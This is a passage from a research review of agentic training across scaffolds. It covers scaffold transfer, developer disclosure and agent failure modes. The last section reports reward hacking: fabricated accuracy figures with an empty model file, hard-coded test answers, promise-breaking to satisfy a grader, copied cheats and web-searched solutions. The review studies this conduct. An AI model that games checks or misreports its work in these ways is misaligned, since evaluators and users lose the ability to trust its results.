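| Untrained, minimal | 31.0% | 26.8% | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| Untrained, specialised | 39.0% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 41.7% |
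| Trained, minimal | 44.0% | 58.9% | 30.0% | 44.3% |

The trained model used between 27% and 87% fewer input tokens than the untrained model did in the specialised scaffold, because it didn't need the long instructions. Its lead over the untrained model in that scaffold could be due to chance, since the gap was 6 of 56 test scenarios on AppWorld and 5 of 100 spreadsheet tasks. Its improvement over the untrained model in the minimal scaffold is much too large to be chance. However, the trained scores come from three separate models. A single model trained on all three kinds of task averaged 35.8%.

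The chemistry results show that a scaffold's specialised knowledge and tools are hard to transfer to a model through training. The spreadsheet and AppWorld scaffolds mostly enforced procedures, such as inspecting a file before changing it. The chemistry scaffold also supplied knowledge about reactions and a program that checks whether a proposed molecule is valid, and the trained model recovered only part of its benefit. GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar pattern without this training. The specialised scaffolds changed its scores by less than 2 points on spreadsheets and AppWorld but raised its chemistry score from 50% to 66%. A strong model seems to already know most of the procedures but still benefit from specialised tools.

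Ye and colleagues also identified 28 behaviours that the untrained model showed in the specialised scaffold but not in the minimal one, and checked whether the trained model showed them on the same tasks. On average, it did so 82.3% of the time. It stopped after delivering a finished spreadsheet in 21 of 28 cases and avoided repeating failed calls in 22 of 31, but it fetched every page of a long result in only 21 of 53. Funnel's agent lacked this last behaviour when it repeated a database query 254 times.

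The average probably overstates the effect of training, because the researchers selected tasks where the untrained model had not shown the behaviour in a single run. In a second run, the untrained model would have shown the behaviour on some of those tasks by chance.

The student seems to learn more from corrections to its own work than from good example solutions or leaked answers. In the chemistry experiment, the student scored 12% after imitating GPT-5.6 Sol's trajectories, although that model had succeeded on 52% of the training tasks. Giving the reviewer the correct answers raised success during data collection to 98.6%, but the student then scored only 15% on new tasks, half its score with the scaffold's guidance.

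Tang and colleagues found a similar problem with answers in RL. Their method, HarnessAdapt-RL, trains Qwen3.5-9B on 1,058 coding tasks while other models supply two kinds of help, which are skills, and tools and hooks. Skills are written advice on when and why a repair strategy applies. Tools and hooks are changes to the scaffold. A hook is an automatic message, such as a warning about a failed test. None of the models in the next table had access to skills during the final tests.

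| Help during RL | Scaffold in the test | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Minimal | 47.8% | 24.7% | 33.3% |
| Skills | Minimal | 52.2% | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Skills | With the new tools and hooks | 54.2% | 33.3% | 36.9% |
| Skills, tools and hooks | Minimal | 52.8% | 29.6% | 35.0% |
| Skills, tools and hooks | With the new tools and hooks | 57.6% | 37.3% | 39.7% |

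The benefit of the skills persisted after the researchers removed them. Across all the test tasks, the model trained with skills scored 2.8 points higher than the one trained without help (95% interval 1.0 to 4.6). But training with hints that nearly gave the answer produced a worse model than plain RL did. Those hints let the model skip finding the relevant code, and they doubled the number of groups in which every attempt passed, from which the model could learn nothing.

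When the model trained with tools and hooks had to work without them, its scores fell by 4.8, 7.7 and 4.7 points on the three benchmarks. In the minimal scaffold, it scored only 0.7 points higher overall than the model trained with skills alone, a difference that chance could explain. Training had taught it to use the tools well, since it gained 2.5 points more from them than the other model did, but it kept almost none of their benefit once they were removed.

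The contrast with Harness-Zero is probably due to how the scaffold's help reached the model. Ye and colleagues turned the scaffold's guidance into commands that the student could still issue afterwards, whereas Tang and colleagues let the scaffold do some of the work itself. For example, when their agent began to run fewer tests, the model in charge of the tools changed the patch-preparation tool to run related tests automatically, which left the agent little reason to learn to run them.

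Both experiments used a model with nine billion parameters, and Tang and colleagues trained each version only once. Their intervals therefore reflect variation from the choice of test tasks but not variation between training runs.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't repeat such experiments on the leading closed models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the training tasks, the reward rules or the earlier versions of the weights. Outsiders can't measure, for instance, how much o3's training in tool use changed its recovery from errors, or how much of that training took place in OpenAI's own scaffold.

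Poolside is more open, although its models compete with open models of similar size and not with the strongest systems. After the initial training on text and code, it trained them in three stages. The first used about 60 billion tokens of chat, reasoning and agent data. The second was SFT, in three passes of about 40 billion tokens each, with agent trajectories making up 78% to 85% of the total (the report's figures differ slightly). The third was RL with automatic checks. Poolside identifies the teacher behind part of the SFT data only as "an open-source teacher model".

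Poolside also reports that, without special precautions, its models tended to lose the ability to follow restrictions in the system prompt during RL, such as a ban on certain tools. More than half of the agent tasks then earned no reward because the model had broken a rule before its code was checked. The company responded by adding invented restrictions to the tasks used to produce its SFT data, so that the model saw examples that both solved the problem and obeyed the rules. This also improved the model's success rate on ordinary coding tasks.

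Poolside trained its models on 1.3 billion tokens of trajectories from other scaffolds, including OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, to help the models work in unfamiliar scaffolds. But the RL stage used the same scaffold, tools and message format that Poolside ships to customers.

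## Do trained models depend on the scaffold they were trained in?

Poolside mixes several scaffolds into its training data because a model trained in only one may do much worse in others. The size of the drop varies greatly. Some small open models lose more than half their score when moved to a different scaffold, while METR found that two leading commercial models did about as well in its own general scaffolds as in their developers' scaffolds.

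### Moving fine-tuned models to other scaffolds

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, ran four open coding models with 30 to 32 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified in four scaffolds. They compared these models with the two base models from which other developers had trained them. SWE-Lego and Nebius's model had learned from trajectories recorded in OpenHands, an open-source coding scaffold. SERA came from a different training pipeline, and Nex-N1 had learned from trajectories in many formats.

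Claude Code normally works only with Anthropic's models. The researchers therefore wrote a program that intercepts a scaffold's requests, translates them and sends them to whichever model they want to test, leaving the scaffold unchanged.

The table shows the share of tasks solved. The figures in brackets are the change in points from the base model in the same scaffold.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
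| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% (+23.6) | 44.2% (+21.0) | 8.4% (−10.0) | 37.6% (+29.6) |
| SERA | 54.2% (+25.2) | 33.4% (+10.2) | 35.8% (+17.4) | 26.4% (+18.4) |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% (+21.5) | 50.8% (+27.6) | 26.2% (+7.8) | 15.6% (+7.6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius's model | 49.7% (+24.5) | 46.0% (+19.2) | 35.8% (+8.2) | 20.4% (+6.4) |

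Some models' scores fall sharply when the scaffold changes. Nebius's model dropped from 49.7% in OpenHands to 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego solved only 8.4% of tasks in OpenCode because it wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode could not parse, and most of its trajectories contained no usable action. SERA and Nex-N1 at first failed completely in Claude Code, whose fixed output limit of 32,000 tokens conflicted with the 32,768-token context their developers had tuned them for. The researchers extended the models' context and report the scores after this fix.

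Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the differences between scaffolds, since the base models' scores vary less. Qwen3-32B's scores span 21 points, and the trained models' span 28 to 44. But a model that solves 29% of tasks cannot lose the 29.3 points that Nebius's model lost. Relative losses were not consistently larger after training. Qwen3-32B kept 28% of its OpenHands score in mini-SWE-agent, and all three models trained from it kept a larger share. Nebius's model kept a smaller share than its base model did.

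Much of what the models learned in training was also useful in other scaffolds, though part of their skill was tied to a particular interface. The trained models beat their base models in 15 of the 16 cases, and the only exception was SWE-Lego's parsing failure. On average, training added 23.7 points in OpenHands, 19.5 in Claude Code, 15.5 in mini-SWE-agent and 5.9 in OpenCode. SWE-Lego gained more in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands.

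The trained models' performance may depend less on the scaffold than the table implies. Their OpenHands scores were published by their developers, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other three scaffolds themselves with a limit of 100 turns. Developers have an incentive to publish scores from settings that suit their models.

### What a model learns about its scaffold

The KwaiKAT Team (2026), in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, describes three ways in which a model can overfit to the scaffold in which it does its reinforcement learning:

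- format: the model gets used to one way of writing tool calls, and more of its calls fail to parse when the format changes
- context layout: the model relies on the order in which the scaffold presents the history, and does worse when that order changes
- control flow: the model relies on the scaffold to tell it when to reflect or stop, and fails to plan for itself in a scaffold that gives no such cues

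SWE-Lego's result in OpenCode is a formatting failure, which is the easiest of the three to fix because a developer can write an adapter to translate the calls instead of retraining the model.

The best evidence on context layout is a small experiment in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, Shen and Shu, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, on MiniWoB++, a set of simple tasks on artificial web pages. At each step the model read a record with separate fields for the task, the state of the page and the available actions, then chose an action. After training, it completed 85.0% of tasks. When the researchers reversed the order of the fields and changed nothing else, the model's preferred action changed in 52% of situations and its success rate fell to 19.2%.

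Other changes in presentation hurt performance less. Reassigning the codes that stood for the actions lowered success to between 57.1% and 68.2%, while displaying the menu of actions as a list left success at 86.0%.

The tasks were small enough for Mu and colleagues to calculate the best possible behaviour exactly, so they could separate the quality of a scaffold from the model's ability to use it. They write the agent's average return *J* as

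*J* = *C* − *M*

The ceiling *C* is the best return that any model could achieve in that scaffold. The mismatch *M* is the return that this particular model loses by departing from the best choices:

*M* = τ/(1 − γ) × E[KL(π ‖ π\*)]

Here π is the model's probabilities for the possible actions, and π\* is the optimal probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, averaged over the situations the model reaches. The discount γ is below 1, so later steps have less weight. The return includes a penalty, scaled by τ, for moving away from the untrained model's behaviour.

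Reversing the fields left the ceiling at 0.438 but raised the mismatch from 0.015 to 0.484, so the return fell from 0.423 to −0.046. The whole loss came from the model's failure to recognise a situation it had already learned to handle.

Under this formula, training in a fixed scaffold changes only the mismatch, but a new scaffold can change both the ceiling and the mismatch. A better scaffold can therefore lower the score of a model that has not been trained in it. Mu and colleagues found this when they let the agent make two clicks in one step. The change raised the ceiling slightly, but it raised the trained model's mismatch about ten times as much, and its success rate fell. After further training in the new scaffold, the model did better than before the change, and better than a copy given the same amount of extra training in the old scaffold.

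They repeated the exercise with nine swaps that lowered the trained model's return at first but still left room for improvement. In seven, the new scaffold had a higher ceiling and the model ended up better than it had started. In the other two, the ceiling was lower and further training brought no gain. So a developer who rejects a new scaffold after testing it on an existing model may be rejecting the better scaffold.

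Nobody can calculate the ceiling for real coding work, so Mu and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in place of the optimum. They estimated the ceiling and the mismatch for Qwen3.5-9B in five coding scaffolds. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on Terminal-Bench Lite ranged from 47.9% to 64.1%, depending on the scaffold. It was highest in Terminus-2, which had a middling estimated ceiling (0.431) and the smallest estimated mismatch (0.134). Mini-SWE-agent came second, with the highest estimated ceiling (0.631) but a large mismatch (0.335).

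The difference between the two estimates ranked all five scaffolds correctly, which neither estimate did alone. A random ordering would have a 1 in 120 chance of being correct. However, the estimates come from three tasks, and the reported margins of error on the accuracies are about 3 to 8 points, so the true order of neighbouring scaffolds is uncertain.

### Is planning the main cause?

Thangarajah and colleagues consider control flow, the third of KwaiKAT's causes, the most important. Scaffolds differ in whether they ask for a written plan and in how they steer the model between exploring, editing and recovering from failures. They suggest that a model learns its scaffold's control flow during training and performs poorly in a scaffold with a different one.

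To find out how much plans matter, they ran Qwen3-Coder-30B in Claude Code and varied only the source of the plan:

| Source of the plan | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| No plan | 42.8% |
| The model itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2–56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

The 15-point gain is large, but it does not show that planning habits explain why models do worse in a new scaffold. The planning model could spend up to 500 turns exploring the code before writing anything, so Sonnet's plan probably contained much of the diagnosis. That would help a weaker model in any scaffold, including the one it was trained in.

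A more direct check, in which the researchers asked Nebius's model and Nex-N1 to write their own plans first, produced much smaller effects. Scores in Claude Code and OpenCode rose by 1.8 to 2.4 points. Nex-N1 scored 24 points lower in OpenCode than in OpenHands, so planning first recovered little of the difference. The researchers acknowledge that tool formats, parsers and context handling change along with planning when a model moves to another scaffold, and that they did not isolate the effect of any of them.

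They also tried to train the model to plan. They had GLM-4.7 work on real coding issues in Claude Code, first planning and then carrying out the plan, and kept 576 trajectories that solved the issue. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on these trajectories with supervised learning and tested it in three scaffolds.

| Scaffold | Untrained, no plan | Trained, no plan | Untrained, own plan | Trained, own plan |
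| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code (used in training) | 42.8% | 52.8% | 48.2% | 55.8% |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.6% | 47.4% | 49.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4% | 39.2% | 37.2% | 42.4% |

Without a plan, training added 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. With a plan, it added 7.6, 5.2 and 2.0, respectively. The paper reports larger gains for the two unfamiliar scaffolds, 7.0 points in mini-SWE-agent and 3.4 in OpenCode, because it compares the trained model with a plan to the untrained model without one. If single runs have the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 2.1. The OpenCode gains could therefore be due to chance, while those in mini-SWE-agent are more convincing but not conclusive.

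A second version of the model learned only from the planning phases. It solved 53.8% of tasks in Claude Code without writing a plan, slightly more than the version that learned from whole runs. Thangarajah and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned Claude Code's way of structuring work. A simpler explanation may be that it mainly learned to navigate code with Claude Code's tools, since the planning phases averaged about 25 turns and exploring a codebase takes many tool calls.

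The fully trained model did not get worse when the scaffold was updated. In a later release of Claude Code, with changed tool definitions, it solved 54.6% of tasks without a plan and 57.2% with one, both slightly higher than in the release used for training.

### Training in several scaffolds

In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that training a model in one scaffold can improve its performance in scaffolds it has never seen. They trained two versions of an office assistant from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, using the same tasks and the same combination of SFT and RL. One version trained only in ZeroClaw, a lightweight scaffold, and the other trained in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. The scores are the share of tasks solved in a single attempt on ClawEval, a test of everyday office work.

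| Training | In ZeroClaw | In OpenClaw | In Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

This is broadly consistent with the coding results, since in both studies skill learned in one scaffold carried over only partly to others. Training in ZeroClaw added 13.5 points there but only 3.3 in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. The OpenClaw gain was about a third, and the Codex gain about a quarter, of what the model gained when its training included that scaffold.

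Training in all three scaffolds probably helped so much in Codex because it gave the model practice at consulting text files to learn about its tools. Yu and colleagues described the benchmark's tools this way in OpenClaw and Codex, which do not make it easy to register new tools. ZeroClaw lets a developer register them directly, so a model trained only there had never practised using such files. The model trained in all three also scored 2.5 points higher in ZeroClaw than the model trained only there.

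A change of scaffold can also raise a trained model's score. Peng and colleagues tested their own office assistant in a ReAct-style loop and in ZeroClaw. The share of tasks it completed in all three attempts was 31.7% in the ReAct-style loop and 41.0% in ZeroClaw. Yu and colleagues found that the untrained model also does better in ZeroClaw, so the scaffold seems to suit this kind of task.

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, studied which scaffolds to train in. They divided a scaffold into five parts: the system prompt, the tools, the format of returned results, context handling, and the workflow. They wrote three versions of each part. One version of the tools, for example, replaces their names with meaningless identifiers and adds decoy tools that do nothing. These versions combine into 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 scaffolds.

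Training in every possible scaffold would leave little of a fixed budget for each, so Bai and colleagues chose a balanced subset in which any version of one part occurs with any version of another equally often. Two parts with three versions each have nine pairings, so the number of scaffolds must be a multiple of nine. For five parts with three versions each, a theorem on balanced designs also requires at least 1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11 scaffolds. The smallest number that meets both conditions is 18, with each pairing occurring twice.

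They trained two Qwen3 models with RL, either in one scaffold or across all 18, and tested them in 18 other combinations of the same parts and in Claude Code. The table shows their GRPO results, averaged over three benchmarks of office and professional tasks.

| Model | RL training | New combinations | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | One scaffold | 31.1% | 28.6% |
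| Qwen3-4B | 18 scaffolds | 40.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | None | 30.8% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One scaffold | 39.1% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 18 scaffolds | 44.4% | 41.2% |

Training in one scaffold again improved average performance in other scaffolds, and training in 18 improved it more, with almost no loss in the original scaffold. On one of the benchmarks, the larger model scored 59.8% in the original scaffold after training there alone, and 48.1% in the new combinations. After training across 18 scaffolds, it scored 59.6% in the original scaffold and 58.6% in the new combinations.

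Claude Code is a harder test than the new combinations because they contain only parts that appeared in training. On the same benchmark, variety raised the larger model's score by 10.5 points in the new combinations but by 3.6 points in Claude Code.

The choice of scaffolds mattered more than their number. With the smaller model on the same benchmark, going from one training scaffold to three added 11.4 points in the new combinations and 4.8 in Claude Code, and going from three to 18 added another 4.0 and 1.6. The model scored 4.9 and 2.6 points lower when trained in 18 scaffolds picked at random than in the balanced 18. Training in all 243 on the same budget also gave lower scores than the balanced 18, even though the 243 included the combinations used in the test.

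Training in a single complex scaffold also worked less well than training in many simpler ones. Models that did their RL in OpenClaw averaged 33.4% and 36.3% when run in Claude Code, about four to five points below the models trained across 18 simpler scaffolds.

It is difficult to train models in commercial scaffolds such as Codex because these scaffolds run their own loop, which the training program cannot access. Yu and colleagues solve this by placing a proxy between the scaffold and the model. The scaffold sends its requests as usual, and the proxy passes them to the model in training. The proxy also records every prompt and reply and gives the record to the training program with the final score.

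KwaiKAT uses a similar gateway but bypasses the standard chat interface, which converts the whole conversation into tokens again at each call. The team found that in runs of around 200 turns, this left about 40% of samples with tokens that differed from those the model had produced. RL on these samples would train the model on outputs it never gave.

KwaiKAT trains its coding model in mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw, OpenHands and others, and varies the tool format, context handling and control flow. It also injects faults such as missing packages and truncated outputs. However, the model's main benchmark scores all come from Claude Code, so they don't measure how well it transfers between scaffolds.

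Training on varied formats doesn't always make a model perform equally well across scaffolds. Nex-N1, which was trained on many formats, did as well in Claude Code as in OpenHands, but it solved only 26.2% of tasks in OpenCode and 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent. Thangarajah and colleagues infer that mixing scaffolds is not enough. The evidence for that is weak because it comes from one model, with no version trained in a single scaffold for comparison. Bai's results suggest a narrower conclusion, that a mixture helps most when it covers the ways later scaffolds will differ. The mini-SWE-agent version in Thangarajah's test has no tool-calling interface, and Nex-N1's training may have included little that resembled it.

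Peng and colleagues' coding agent performed more evenly across scaffolds. After SFT, its scores in OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent were only about two points apart, even though about a ninth of its training trajectories came from OpenHands and the rest from mini-SWE-agent.

### Frontier models in native and neutral scaffolds

If the leading commercial models depended on their scaffolds as much as some of these open models do, they should do much better in Claude Code or Codex than in another developer's scaffold. METR tested this on its time-horizon tasks by comparing Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe.

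Neither native scaffold had a significant advantage. METR used a bootstrap, resampling the results at random many times and recalculating both time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, nearly an even split. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so GPT-5 may have done slightly worse in its developer's scaffold. METR's earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not found major improvements from native scaffolds either.

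The comparison was demanding because METR tested each native scaffold against the stronger of its own two scaffolds for that model. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe. METR also calls its connections to Claude Code and Codex rough, and thinks that small changes, such as a prompt not to give up early, could moderately improve their results. A shortage of tokens does not seem to explain the results, since Opus 4.5's time horizon in Claude Code barely changed when METR raised its budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens.

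The trajectories contained some odd behaviour:

- GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a short report to a user who did not exist, offering for instance to commit its changes to the repository.
- Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once wrote a four-step plan and discovered at the last step that its solution was poor. It submitted the solution anyway and did not try another approach.
- In a task that allowed only a limited number of queries to a function, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code several times used up most of them with an automated script that forgot to print the results.

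METR suggests that the reason for the first of these is that Claude Code and Codex are mostly for interactive work, in which a person checks in regularly, while no one checks in during METR's tasks. Opus's tendency to stick to its plan may come from Claude Code's instructions to keep a to-do list, though METR is only guessing about the model's tendency not to reopen finished items.

In later comparisons, too, models gained little or nothing from running in their developer's own scaffold. GPT-5.4 scored only about two points higher in Codex than in the command-line scaffold that Lin and colleagues started from, and Liu and Han found no consistent advantage to running Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code.

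Frontier models can still do badly in a scaffold that doesn't suit them. In Lin and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 did far worse in OpenCode than in either of those scaffolds. Gupta and colleagues had to adapt the editing tools in their plain loop to particular models.

### Why might frontier models transfer better?

One likely reason is broader training. The experiments by Yu and Bai show that training in several scaffolds helps, although Nex-N1's sharp falls in two scaffolds show that varied training does not guarantee good transfer. OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial reason to train for variety because they sell model access to customers who build their own scaffolds, but they have not published enough about their training to confirm that they do so.

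Another possibility is that a stronger model adapts as it works. It can read an unfamiliar tool definition, try a call and learn from the error message. The two-billion-parameter model that failed when its input fields changed order couldn't adapt this way because it had to pick an action code directly from a menu.

If more capable models depend less on the scaffold they were trained in, larger models should gain less from training in many scaffolds. Bai's results do not settle whether they do. With GRPO, training in 18 scaffolds instead of one raised the Claude Code average by 8.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 5.8 for the 30-billion-parameter one. With PPO, another RL algorithm, the larger model gained more, at 6.3 points compared with 2.5 for the smaller one. Both models are also far weaker than Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.

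Compatibility may explain part of the difference. Commercial models have an established tool-call format that other developers' scaffolds support, so a failure like SWE-Lego's in OpenCode is unlikely. METR also read the trajectories of tasks on which the native scaffolds did unusually badly, and it corrected scores where its own software had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. An ordinary user who connects a new open model to a scaffold may never notice such a fault.

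Equal scores do not prove that a model is independent of its scaffold. In Mu and colleagues' terms, Opus 4.5 could have a smaller mismatch in Claude Code because it was trained there, while Claude Code could have a lower ceiling for unattended work because Anthropic designed it for use with a person present. If the two effects cancelled out, the scores would be the same as if the model transferred perfectly. Separating the effects would require testing the model in both scaffolds before and after its agentic training, and only the developers have the earlier weights.

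## Which failures remain or appear in trained agents?

The strongest models format their tool calls correctly and cope with unfamiliar scaffolds, so they rarely get stuck as 2023 agents did. More of their failures now end with a normal closing message but a wrong result. Some trained agents also cheat on the checks used to score them, or take actions the user never authorised.

### From stuck runs to wrong results

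*WorldBench* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,600 office tasks in seven languages, such as updating a spreadsheet and emailing a colleague about it. Every model ran in the same scaffold, with a limit of 30 steps. A run counted as a full success only if the agent completed the task and left every unrelated file unchanged.

| Model | Hit the step limit | Ended normally | Passed the task's checks | Full success |
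| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 88% | 59.3% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 82% | 60.0% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25% | 68% | 50.3% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34% | 58% | 40.9% | 24.1% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 58% | 35% | 21.5% | 10.8% |

Ranaldi and colleagues attribute 43% of the failures of EuroLLM-9B, the weakest model, to the step limit. The stronger models failed most often by producing wrong output. Raising the limit from 30 steps to 50 added only 0.3 to 1.9 points for the six models they tested, because the agents spent the extra steps rereading files and making useless edits.

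The table also shows how often failed runs ended normally, as if they had succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended 88% of its runs normally but fully succeeded in only 49.2%, so at least 76% of its failures ended normally. For EuroLLM-9B, the share was at most 39%. The nine models differ in size and age as well as training, so this comparison doesn't show that agentic training caused the difference. It is consistent with *LEGO-RL*, in which training reduced malformed calls and more runs ended with an explicit finish.

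A stuck run is easy to detect because the agent reaches a limit or runs up a bill without producing a result. A wrong run can end with the same message as a right one, so someone has to check the work itself, and even that check may miss the error. In one Italian task, the agent had to mark a case as expired in the current register of deadlines. It first marked the case in an outdated copy, then found the current register and marked it there too. The check on the current register passed, and only a comparison of all the files before and after the run revealed the mistaken change to the outdated copy. In 17% of the runs where Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the task's own checks, it had changed a file that it should have left alone.

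Strong coding agents also still repeat work, although a run that repeats itself can succeed. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,200 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified for agents that reread code they had already retrieved, rewrote nearly identical scripts, or reran the same tests without changing the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, at least one of these behaviors occurred in 79% of tasks in Claude Code and 97% in mini-SWE-agent, and these behaviors accounted for about 7% and 21% of the cost, respectively.

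Much of this waste depends on the scaffold, since the model was the same. Mini-SWE-agent's shell commands often give little feedback after an edit, which leads the model to read the file again. In Claude Code, subagents return summaries instead of the code they have read, and half of the repeated reading came from the main agent retrieving that code again.

### How reinforcement learning can teach cheating

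Reward hacking means earning the score without doing the intended task. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers who use reinforcement learning must design training tasks carefully, or models may settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

Suppose a model must write a function that counts the working days between two dates, and the tests check three pairs of dates. The model makes eight attempts. In seven, it writes a general function that mishandles public holidays and fails the tests. In the eighth, it reads the test file and writes a function that passes by returning the expected answers for those three pairs. Under GRPO, the eighth attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and each of the other seven gets −0.38. Training therefore makes the model more likely to read the tests and hard-code the expected answers, and less likely to write the nearly correct general function.

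If most of the honest attempts had passed, training would have strengthened them too. The danger is greatest on tasks the model can't yet solve, where a cheat may be the only attempt in the group that passes. Hidden tests with other dates would remove the reward for this cheat, but the model may find another gap in the scoring.

In a test from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, then train and evaluate a prediction model. It read the program that would check its submission and worked out that the program never loaded the trained model. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty model file. In its reasoning, it described this as producing a valid submission under time pressure. Thaman found some explicit rationale in 72% of the cheating episodes.

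### What experiments show about the cause

The most direct evidence on training comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied saved versions of o3 from different points in an RL run that had no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader (the program that scores the model) rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

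The early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so the late version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed would score well. Before reading any of the documents, the late version had already broken the promise at a rate close to 87%.

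The late version was also more capable, but greater capability alone doesn't easily explain the result. Højmark and colleagues also tested neutral choices of coding style on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the model increasingly followed the grader over users or leadership, while its preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The trend's strength varied between tasks, and the results don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released. Siding with the grader seems related to cheating, though it isn't the same thing. A version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b trained to reward-hack shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

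Thaman compared 13 models on multi-step tasks that had an honest solution but also offered shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two share an architecture and initial training, but V3 was then trained mainly with supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight from the base model to RL. Thaman calls the comparison observational because all of the later training differs. RL may have taught R1-Zero to cheat, or supervised examples of ordinary helpful work may have taught V3 not to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks, so recent models trained to use tools don't necessarily cheat often.

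Thaman also summarises three earlier pieces of work. METR reported in 2025 that o3 had reward-hacked during its evaluations. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding tests that no honest solution could pass, so any model that passed had cheated. Anthropic's 2025 study of RL in production coding environments found that a model that learned to reward-hack could then deceive and sabotage in some other tests, and that certain changes to training reduced this effect.

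A cheat can also spread between agents without any change to their weights. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

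Agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record. Of these agents, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In these experiments, the agents' context, which a scaffold controls, caused the increase. Training may still explain why the models were so ready to copy.

Prompts also affect how often agents cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, agents passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. Agents solved only 26.1% of tasks legitimately. A strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more when told not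 to, but each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so chance could explain some of those increases.

Greater capability can increase cheating by helping a model find more loopholes, or reduce it by letting the model solve more tasks honestly. Thaman found that models with almost no cheating on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, so a low rate on easy tasks may not carry over to harder ones.

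Native scaffolds don't prevent reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025) observed explicit reward hacking by both Codex and Claude Code on programming tasks. DebugML also describes widespread cheating by the agents' developers on a leading agent benchmark, uncovered with Meerkat, a tool that audits large collections of agent runs.

### How much current models cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the share of cheating runs over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the range of results and says that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times.

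| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
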